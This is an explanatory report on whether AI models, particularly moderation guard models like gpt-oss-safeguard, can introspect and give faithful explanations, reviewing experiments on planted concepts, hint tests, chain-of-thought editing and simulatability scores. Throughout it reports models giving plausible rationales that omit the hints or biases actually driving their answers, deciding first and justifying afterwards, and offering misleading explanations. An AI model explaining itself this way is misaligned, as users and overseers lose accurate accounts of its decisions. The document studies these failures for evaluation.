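To plant a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a representation of that word. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it noticed one, and added the representation to its activations while it answered. A trial succeeded only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the word.

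He used 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time with the most favourable settings. When he injected nothing, none of the released Claude models he tested reported an injected thought in 100 trials. In one demonstration he injected a representation of text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported something to do with loudness or shouting, which is the kind of report the cooking forum would have wanted from its classifier.

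The model still failed four times in five. After Lindsey planted "ocean", it denied in one reply that it had detected an injected thought, then said that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Even when it succeeded, it gave details about how the thought felt, which Lindsey could not verify and suspected it had made up. Its successes also depended on the explanation he had given it beforehand. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without that explanation, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the planted concept. Users who ask a moderation model for its reasons don't give it such an explanation either.

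Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the moderator's question, because it concerns something the model appears to have just said. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally, the model answered that the word was an accident. If he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the word, it tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests that its answer drew on those earlier activations as well as the text.

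That is the best evidence that a model in the same conversation can draw on the state it was in when it answered. It also shows how to mislead a model, since this one claimed a word it hadn't chosen. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better. The two most capable models did best in his tests, but among the others, more capable models did not reliably do better.

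### What the critics found

Outside researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used models with public weights and added a condition that Lindsey had left out. Some prompts told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, without any change to its activations. A model that was monitoring its internal states should be able to tell such a prompt apart from a concept planted in its activations.

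Two of the models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, at first reproduced Lindsey's result, detecting a fair number of planted thoughts with few false alarms. But they also reported planted thoughts when only the prompt had changed. When asked to choose between a changed prompt, changed activations and no change, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be noticing only that something is unusual. They leave open whether models can introspect, but say the experiments so far haven't shown it.

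In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) planted 821 concepts in a Qwen model and a Llama model. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, the models could detect that something had happened but couldn't identify the concept. This would be a serious limitation for moderation, because users need to know what influenced a verdict, not just that something unusual did.

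Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to read their own activations. In one, researchers gave a model short statements, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label derived from the model's activations. The model learned to predict the labels for new statements, but a simple classifier given only the words did as well or better. In a related experiment on conflicting facts, the classifier was given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model, Gemma 3-27B.

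The same doubt applies to explanations of moderation verdicts. A model's explanation that it flagged the Northside post for comparing people to rats may be based on its earlier activations, or it may be based only on the text of the post, where any reader could find the comparison.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) changed models' hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, so the models could not simply read the answer from the text. It reports that the changes affected what the models said about themselves, and that the models processed the information internally before answering. This is closer to the kind of evidence Singh and colleagues asked for. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published a month later, still calls the evidence as a whole "mixed".

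### Training a model to explain itself

Special training might connect a model's explanations to its computations, even if ordinary training doesn't. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* with Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to the end of multiple-choice questions, then asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. They could check the replies exactly by deleting the hint and running the question again.

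Before training, the model got the whole reply right 8.9% of the time. It predicted that the hint affected its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. After training on examples with the correct replies, it scored 83.4%, better than another model that had the same training. On a harder task, predicting what would happen if the researchers replaced some of its activations, its score rose from 5% to 64%.

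A forum could train its model in much the same way, by deleting sentences from thousands of old posts, recording how the verdicts change and teaching the model to predict those changes. The model could then predict for a moderator that it would not have flagged a post under Rule 4 without the sentence "They breed like rats". For one post, deleting the sentence and running the model again would be simpler and more reliable. A trained explanation would save effort when there are many deletions to try, and it could also suggest which to try first.

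Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which they left unchanged, so strictly speaking the copy wasn't explaining itself. If a forum trained its working model instead, the model's verdicts might change along with its explanations. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes situations people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods, and they worry that better explanations will tempt people to skip the check.

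Training can also make models much better at noticing planted concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. The models named 71.2% of concepts that had not been part of the training. Macar and colleagues take this as support for their view that models can introspect more than they normally show. A sceptic could reply that the training built a special-purpose detector, and Singh and colleagues left specially trained models out of their tests for that reason. The training also made the models worse at refusing requests they should refuse.

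### People do it too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published "Telling more than we can know", a paper about how badly people explain their own behaviour. In its best-known experiment, shoppers chose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. Nearly all of them denied that position had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it might have.

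The shoppers gave the kind of reason that normally explains choosing one pair of stockings over another, just as Claude, in the addition example, gave the method that normally explains a sum. Neither had to be lying. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain themselves by drawing on shared ideas about what causes what, so an onlooker could have given the same explanation. A human moderator who removes the Northside post may also be wrong about why, so a platform that replaces moderators with a model isn't giving up a perfect source of explanations.

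People aren't always this bad at it. Plunkett and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues in which the weights people reported correlated with the weights they used at about 0.80, the highest figure anyone has found. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained reached 0.74 and 0.75, though on different tasks. Nisbett and Wilson's findings therefore don't show that every explanation from a person or a model is invented.

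The comparison with the shoppers works best when the model answers in the same conversation, because the shoppers had at least made the choice themselves a moment earlier. A model in a new session doesn't remember the decision, but it still has the same tendencies. Grok was more like someone who wasn't in the shop.

Models are also easier to test than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. A forum can rerun a logged case with the details rearranged and no memory of the first run, whereas the researchers couldn't erase a shopper's memory, rearrange the stockings and ask for the same choice again.

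## Is the reasoning written before a verdict the reason for it?

An explanation that a model writes after its verdict cannot have caused that verdict. Some newer moderation models write their reasoning first, so it could have affected the verdict. Researchers test this by changing the reasoning to see whether the verdict changes, or by adding something to the input that ought to appear in the reasoning and checking whether it does.

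### How gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate number of weights in billions. OpenAI made both by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced a set of ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard.

A forum sends the model the policy prompt in one message and the post in another. OpenAI's user guide recommends dividing the policy into instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and a few short borderline examples. For Rule 4, the examples might list "he eats like a pig" as allowed and "they are vermin" as forbidden. The forum can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

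The model's response has two parts, which OpenAI calls channels. The model works through the policy in free text in the reasoning channel, then gives its answer in the output channel in whatever format the forum requested. For the Northside post, the reasoning channel might hold several paragraphs on whether "breed like rats" compares people to animals, and the output channel might hold only the digit 1, meaning a violation.

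When the model writes the 1, its input includes the policy, the post and its own reasoning, so a sentence such as "this compares people to animals" can make a 1 more likely. But the model could also reach its verdict from the policy and the post alone, in which case the reasoning would make no difference.

OpenAI developed this approach with Safety Reasoner and says that rewarding it for matching experts' judgments "taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment". But a reward for the right verdict doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is a true account of how the model reached it, so a correct verdict would get the same reward even if the reasoning before it were irrelevant.

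OpenAI says in *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), its technical report on the two models, that it put no direct optimisation pressure on their chains of thought. This is one reason to trust the reasoning, because rewarding it for sounding good might have taught the models to write respectable reasons regardless of what drove their verdicts.

### What the scores count

The technical report gives these results for OpenAI's main internal test:

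| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss, larger version | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss, smaller version | 32.1% |

The moderation model's score of 46.3% comes from a strict measure. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent mistakes, would score about 47%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the 46.3% score.

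The extra training helped, since the larger model scored almost 14 points higher than the gpt-oss model it came from. Its scores were much higher on two public tests that didn't require a match on several policies. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of violations caught, was 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot.

All these tests score only the labels, not the reasoning. If the model flagged the Northside post under Rule 4 because of the phone number, it would get full marks.

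### A claim and a warning

The user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard says the model can "tell you why it made the decision it made". OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, warns that the chain of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect OpenAI's standard policies or the policy the model is supposed to interpret.

The two statements can both be true, because reasoning can be wrong about the policy and still cause the verdict. Suppose the model flags the Northside post because its reasoning cites a Rule 9 against insulting neighbourhoods, but the forum has no Rule 9. The reasoning misstates the policy but accurately explains why the model made a bad decision. An engineer would find that useful, although the forum couldn't send it to the user as a justification.

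Conversely, the model could quote Rule 4 word for word and apply it sensibly, even though the verdict would have been the same whatever the reasoning said. OpenAI's warning therefore doesn't disprove the guide's claim, but neither document reports a test that would support that claim.

### Deciding first and justifying afterwards

The guide advises forums that want an explanation in the output to ask the model to "decide, then justify briefly". It suggests one or two sentences or a few bullet points, without step-by-step reasoning. In the guide's sample output, the model reports a violation, then gives the category, the rule numbers and its confidence, and finally explains: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing."

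That last sentence is a rationale. The model writes it after the verdict, unlike the reasoning, so it can't have influenced the verdict. A forum that stores only the output channel keeps the rationale but loses the reasoning, which might have influenced the verdict.

OpenAI says that the model reasons more carefully when a forum requires a rationale. This is possible, because the request is part of the policy prompt, which the model reads before it starts reasoning. But any such benefit comes from the request rather than from writing the rationale, which the model does after giving its verdict.

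The rationale could still be a faithful summary of the reasoning, but results for gpt-oss-120b, the model from which OpenAI made the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, are discouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested models with public weights on questions that contained planted hints. gpt-oss-120b acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases, but never in its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale showed a similar gap, acknowledging the hint in its reasoning in 97.8% of cases and in its answers in 5.3%. Nobody has published the same comparison for gpt-oss-safeguard, and a model might mention more if the forum asked for a rationale. Still, a forum that shows users only the final answer may omit the most informative part of the output.

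Some descriptions of moderation models blur this distinction. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a model that outputs a safety judgment, the categories violated and a written critique. It calls the critique an "explicit intermediate representation of the model's decision process", but lists it last. If the model writes the three parts in that order, the critique can't be an intermediate step towards the judgment.

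### Planted hints

The best-known way to test a chain of thought is to add something to the question that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, they gave the models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Planted biases like this one cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. On questions about social stereotypes, the models gave stereotyped answers and explained them without mentioning the stereotype.

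Those models produced a chain of thought only when prompted to. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. Some hints were opinions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A), and others put the answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, on average Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

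By 2026, some models were doing much better, as the 93.0% for gpt-oss-120b suggests. But *Lie to Me* also shows how much these figures depend on the scoring method. The overall rate at which reasoning was judged to acknowledge a hint's influence was 69.7% with one method and 82.6% with another. Across all the model families, reasoning was less faithful about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. This result needs some caution, because the two methods disagreed most about sycophancy hints, which tempt a model to agree with someone.

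Social pressure is common in moderation. For example, a forum might tell its model that 40 members have reported a post. If the reports change the verdict, the reasoning should mention them, but it might discuss only the post's wording. The forum could test this by having the model judge the same posts with and without the reports, then reading the reasoning whenever the verdict changed. No published study seems to have run this test on gpt-oss-safeguard.

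A failed hint test shows that the reasoning left out something that mattered, but the rest of the reasoning may still have affected the verdict. For example, the 40 reports and the argument about Rule 4 might both have swayed the model.

### Cutting, altering and contradicting

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in several ways. In some tests they cut the chain of thought short and made the model answer at once, and in others they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't been relying on the missing or altered text.

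The results varied greatly between tasks. Cutting the reasoning often changed the answer on algebra word problems but hardly ever did on simple science questions. On most of the tasks, larger models tended to rely less on their reasoning than smaller ones, presumably because they could answer without it. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with meaningless dots to test whether extra tokens alone would help, and found no benefit.

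A weakness of this method is that deleting a sentence from the text doesn't delete the information from the model, which may be able to reconstruct it. In 2025, Martin Tutek and colleagues instead tried to remove the content of a reasoning step from the model's weights. This often changed the answer, which is good evidence that the model had depended on that content.

Another approach leaves the reasoning unchanged and checks whether the answer follows from it. *BEAVER* (2025) looked for cases in which two reasoning models wrote safe reasoning but still had a substantial chance of giving an unsafe answer. When the models decided in their reasoning to refuse a request for toxic text, this happened 5.8% of the time for one model and 3.0% for the other. When they drafted secure code in their reasoning, the figures were 22% and 49%.

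Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a different kind of inconsistency in 2025, without planting any hints. They asked models, for example, whether one film came out before another, then asked the same question with the films swapped. Some models answered yes to both and gave a reasonable-looking argument each time, occasionally changing the facts to fit. This happened with 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but with only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The last two, which were trained to reason, were much more consistent, although both had done badly on the hint tests.

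A forum could easily copy this test by asking the model in one session whether the Northside post breaks Rule 4, and in another whether the post complies with it. If the model answers yes both times, at least one of its explanations supports an answer the model was already biased towards.

### Tests on moderation models

Guard models check posts or chatbot conversations against safety rules. No one seems to have published tests that plant hints for gpt-oss-safeguard or edit its reasoning, but researchers have tested other guard models in related ways.

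*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) studied GuardReasoner, a guard that writes a chain of thought before its verdict. When Na had it write new reasoning for the same inputs and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed in only 5.08% of cases. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state also showed that the signal for "harmful" was as strong early in the reasoning as at the verdict. Na concludes that the guard largely decides first and then justifies its decision.

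The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the guard's verdicts don't depend on its reasoning. In an easy case, new chains of thought will mostly argue for the same verdict, so the verdict will usually stay the same whether or not the guard relies on them. A better test would give the guard reasoning for the opposite verdict and check whether its verdict changes.

Na's other experiment is more convincing. He trained the same small language model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once with reasoning and verdicts and once with verdicts only. The average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. On these benchmarks, the model didn't need written reasoning to judge accurately. A model trained to reason might still depend on its reasoning, but this result makes it plausible that it doesn't.

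*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a follow-up on images and text, found that new reasoning changed 2.5% of a guard's verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. That guard took about 10 seconds per verdict, while Na's own guard, which writes no reasoning, took 68 milliseconds. Na suggests adding a separate explanation only when someone audits a decision. This would save a lot of computing, but the explanation would again come after the verdict.

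These guards' training may be part of the problem. GuardReasoner learned from reasoning that supports verdicts already known to be correct. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method, in which a teacher model sees the correct decision and then writes the rationale. A guard trained on such texts gets a lot of practice arguing for a given verdict.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix a more obvious failure. Some guards identify a request as harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, while others write reasoning that supports allowing the content and then label it unsafe. In either case, the reasoning clearly didn't determine the verdict. Their method reduces both errors, and a forum could check its own logs for them. But agreement between reasoning and verdict doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the verdict, because a good rationalisation would agree with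 it too.

### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

Another way to test a guard is to change the policy. *LPG* (2026) took unsafe samples and deleted only the rules they violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases without written thinking and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built specifically to apply custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. The improvement in Qwen3-4B is some of the best evidence that written reasoning can tie a moderation verdict more closely to the policy.

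*LPG* also introduced its own guard, which does most of its policy reasoning internally instead of writing it out. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audited that guard and found that it cited the correct rule 91–95% of the time. But when the audit replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same behaviour and left everything else unchanged, only 7.1% of the guard's verdicts changed.

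This is as if the Northside forum rewrote Rule 4 to let members compare people to animals, and the guard still flagged nearly all the same posts. The guard would be flagging posts that fit a general concept of harmful content and then finding the rule that matched, even though "Violates Rule 4" would look like a precise explanation and would usually name the right rule.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found a milder version of this with real posts from Bluesky. They varied how much of the platform's policy they gave the models, from short definitions of the labels to all 177 rules, and 95% to 96% of a model's predictions stayed the same. When they asked for justifications with supporting excerpts from the policy, two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, each cited only about half the rules.

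Many of the posts were plainly harmless, so there was little reason for most predictions to change, and some rules may not have applied. The details did affect some verdicts, roughly halving the share of random posts that models flagged. But if a model would have given the same verdict without a particular clause, quoting that clause doesn't explain the verdict, even if the clause fits.

The models' citations matched their verdicts. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Majumdar and colleagues see this as a sign that the models interpret the same policy differently. The same pattern would also be expected if each model chose a verdict first and then cited a rule to support it. Editing the reasoning would help distinguish these two explanations.

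### Guards that write less

Several guards released in 2026 write little or no reasoning. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small model from Mistral that takes a question about a post, such as whether it contains threats, and returns a single score. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, November 2026) presents a guard that learned a fixed policy in training instead of reading one from a prompt. It returns 14 scores, one for each category of harm.

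On its developers' own benchmark of conversations with AI assistants, Iris beat both gpt-oss-safeguard models by more than 10 points of F1. Ovalle and colleagues also point out that the probabilities reasoning models assign to their verdicts cluster near 0 and 1, so a platform that raises its threshold to avoid false alarms also misses many real violations.

Other guard models still write some text. *AdaGuard* (September 2026) describes a model that writes one overall analysis and lists the rules a conversation breaks. A different system with the same name, *AdaGuard* (October 2026), has learned to skip the reasoning in easy cases.

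*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-Guard, a guard model that learns to compress a teacher model's written reasoning into internal representations. LR-Guard gives verdicts without writing out its reasoning, 19.4 times faster than the teacher, and turns the representations back into text if someone wants an explanation. The text closely resembles the teacher's reasoning. This shows that LR-Guard can reproduce what the teacher would have written, but not that it reached its own verdict by that reasoning.

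### When a model can't manage without the reasoning

The strongest defence of written reasoning is that a model may need it to reach an answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. The answer then depends partly on the written text, much as the answer to a long multiplication done on paper depends on the digits written along the way, and will be wrong if one of them is changed.

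In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that a model needs to compute its answer from reasoning that only rationalises an answer it could have given anyway. They argued that the well-known cases of unfaithful reasoning mostly involve rationalisation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the idea the same year by changing the hint experiments. A hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is (A)" takes no effort to use, so a model can follow it without mentioning it. METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through several steps to extract the answer. The models then almost always showed those steps in their reasoning.

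This also helps explain an awkward result from Chen and colleagues, in which models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The hints were as easy to follow on those questions as on easier ones. Whether the reasoning mentions the influence someone is looking for depends on how hard that influence is to use.

If a moderation verdict depends on a long argument, the argument will probably appear in the model's written reasoning. But many of the influences that users worry about need no argument. A model can react immediately to capital letters, a dialect or the name of an ethnic group. It could work carefully through five rules in its written reasoning, with every step necessary, and still read an ambiguous sentence as hostile because of the dialect, perhaps without mentioning the dialect.

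### Which moderation cases are hard enough?

No published study seems to have measured which moderation cases a model can't judge without written reasoning, so any answer is an inference from other results. Na's experiment suggests that the usual benchmarks contain few such cases. The Northside post probably isn't one, at least under Rule 4, because "They breed like rats" is an obvious comparison that a capable model should recognise immediately.

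The case would be harder if the forum's rules interacted. Suppose Rule 4 let members quote abuse to condemn it, but not in posts that contained private information, and Rule 7 allowed a business's phone number if the business had published it. The model would have to work out from the thread whether the user was quoting someone and whose number it was, then apply the rules in the right order. It would be much more likely to need its written reasoning to do that.

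*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best indirect evidence. It contains 3,000 policies written for 1,000 chatbot conversations, at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a model can judge each rule separately. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions that change how other rules apply. The hardest level rewrites everything using an invented framework with unfamiliar concepts.

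When Zhang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from low to its highest setting, its results hardly changed at the easiest level. On a measure that gives some credit for near misses, they improved by 5.5 points at the middle level and 14.5 at the hardest. Extra reasoning helped most at the hardest level, as the task-difficulty argument predicts. This doesn't prove that the written steps determined the verdicts, because the researchers didn't test whether altering the steps would change the verdicts.

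The table shows how often models identified exactly the right set of violated rules:

| Model and method | Separate rules | Interacting rules | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This test is demanding because a conversation typically breaks about six rules and a single mistake counts as failure. Even so, the drop for gpt-oss-safeguard is large. Its reasoning is most likely to be the real reason for its verdicts when the rules interact, but when it applies a whole policy of interacting rules, its verdicts are almost never completely right. A user who received that reasoning might be reading an accurate explanation of how the model reached a wrong verdict.

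Asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions laid out, raised the score for interacting rules from 2.0% to 42.3%. A forum with complicated rules would probably want to do the same. But this makes each question simpler, and the model has less need of its written reasoning for simpler questions.

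## How is the faithfulness of an explanation measured?

Editing a chain of thought can show whether a verdict depended on it, but the user usually sees a much shorter explanation, such as "The post compares people to animals, which Rule 4 forbids." Researchers can't look up the model's true reason and compare it with this explanation, so they treat the explanation as a claim about how the model behaves and test whether the claim is true.

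### Changing what the explanation cites

In a counterfactual test, a tester changes the feature that the explanation cites, leaves the rest of the input alone and runs the model again. With the Northside post, the tester might first replace "rats" with "rabbits". Rabbits are animals too, so if the explanation is right, the model should still find a violation of Rule 4. If the tester then removes the comparison, so that the sentence reads "They have huge families", the model should no longer cite Rule 4.

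| With "rabbits" | Without the comparison | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cites Rule 4 | Doesn't cite it | The explanation is right about this post |
| Doesn't cite it | Doesn't cite it | The model reacted to rats, not to animals in general |
| Cites Rule 4 | Cites Rule 4 | Something else in the post was enough for the verdict |
| Doesn't cite it | Cites Rule 4 | Probably chance, or an odd reaction to the new wording |

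If the model allows the "rabbits" version, the explanation is too broad. "Breed like rabbits" is a common joke about large families, and the model may be applying Rule 4 only to comparisons that sound hateful. A user who believed the explanation would wrongly expect the forum to remove "busy as bees".

If the model still cites Rule 4 after the tester removes the comparison to rats, its explanation may be partly right. The comparison and the demand to keep people out of the meeting might each have been enough for the verdict, in which case removing only one would not change it. To find out, the tester would have to remove both or submit the comparison by itself.

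Each version of the post also needs to be run many times. Suppose the model cites Rule 4 in 83 of 100 runs on the original post. If it still cites it in 79 of 100 runs with the comparison removed, the comparison barely mattered, but if it cites it in only 6, the comparison was decisive in most runs.

An explanation can also mislead by omission, so testers change features that it doesn't mention. If the verdict depends on whether the post says "Northside" or "Southside", an explanation that mentions only animals has left out something important. Hint tests check for such omissions. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues published a method in 2023 that also does this, by inserting words into the input.

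### Predicting the next verdict

A counterfactual test requires the tester to decide what an explanation implies, which isn't always obvious. Simulatability measures how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on other inputs, so the observer, rather than the tester, decides what the explanation implies.

The observer, who can be a person or another language model, sees the Northside post, the verdict on it and a related post, and predicts the verdict on the related post. The observer then reads the explanation and predicts again. If the explanation contains something true about how the model judges posts, the new predictions should be more accurate. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) reports that researchers were already testing explanations this way before LLMs.

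Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the improvement into a score, which they call normalised simulatability gain:

> Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer gets 60 of 100 predictions right without the explanations and 70 right with them. The explanations reduce the number of mistakes from 40 to 30, so the gain is 10/40, or 25%. The gain is 100% if the observer gets every prediction right with the explanations, 0% if the explanations don't change the observer's accuracy, and negative if they lower it.

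The division makes easy and hard prediction tasks comparable, since an observer who starts at 90% can't improve by more than 10 percentage points. But it makes the score unstable when the observer has little room to improve. An observer who goes from 98 correct predictions out of 100 to 99 has a gain of 50% from a single prediction. This could be a problem in moderation, because most posts are harmless and an observer could do very well by predicting "no violation" every time. A useful test would need borderline posts, such as "he eats like a pig".

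A high gain doesn't prove that the explanation identifies the cause of the decision. The cooking forum's classifier reacted to capitals, but the explanation "it attacked another member" would still help an observer predict many removals, since attacks were often in capitals. The observer would go wrong only on posts that were attacks or in capitals, but not both, so the score depends heavily on which related posts the tester chooses.

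### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues took their related inputs from real data. Six of their seven datasets contain records about people, with a yes-or-no question about each person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon quit or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a car should hit when it can't avoid everyone.

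The researchers turned each record into a short description, such as a man in his forties with chest pain and normal cholesterol, and asked a model for an answer and an explanation. They also asked it about another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The car dilemmas needed a different way of finding pairs. An observer model then predicted the model's second answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The study used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and five observers to predict the answers of 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families.

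Explanations helped the observers predict the behavior of all 18 models. The gain, measured as a share of the possible improvement in accuracy, ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for one of the smaller Gemma models. With GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, a gain of 34.7%. The smallest models had the lowest gains, but above a modest size, larger models did not reliably have higher ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both had gains of 28.4%, below several much smaller models.

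Explanations improved predictions partly because observers without them expected too many changes. When a model gave the same answer to both records, these observers wrongly predicted a different one in 17% to 39% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for observers with explanations. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, because they already guessed better without explanations. An engineer who already knows a model well might likewise learn less from its explanations than the overall figures suggest.

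For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations in the answers helped observers more than the chains of thought did, possibly because the chains of thought were over five times as long. In the hint tests, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b usually acknowledged hints in its reasoning but never in its answers. A chain of thought can contain an awkward detail that the answer omits and still be a poor guide to what the model will do next.

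### A model's own explanation or another model's

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the top three models in each family:

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
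|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's combined low salary, junior position, age and education. The researchers then asked about a better-educated employee who had been there longer. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

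Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outsider can't get from their answers. This advantage over an outsider can't come only from rereading a chain of thought, because the Gemma 3 models don't write one. In a summary on LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that the models might be introspecting or might simply have learned facts about themselves during training.

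The figures also support a more sceptical reading, because the borrowed explanations achieved roughly 88% to 95% of the gain. A model that knew only the question and the answer could explain another model almost as well as that model could explain itself, much as Nisbett and Wilson said an onlooker could explain a shopper's choice.

### When explanations mislead

Some explanations made observers' predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. In the ten models for which they list results, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, and in 7.7% for GPT-5.2. The label is slightly unfair, because some of those observers might have been wrong even without the explanation.

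In one of the car dilemmas, for example, the car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers on each side it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve and hit the men, which broke the principle it had given. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

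Moral Machines had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for the diabetes records. Some models had negative gains on it, including one Gemma model at −30.4%. Two models had gains of 9.4% and 2.9% in an additional test on questions about social stereotypes. Moderation is probably more like these questions than like diagnosing diabetes, since it also involves moral judgments about people and groups. If so, a platform shouldn't expect its model's explanations to reach a gain of a third.

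The low scores don't necessarily mean the models were hiding prejudice. In the income data, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant features.

### Training for better predictions

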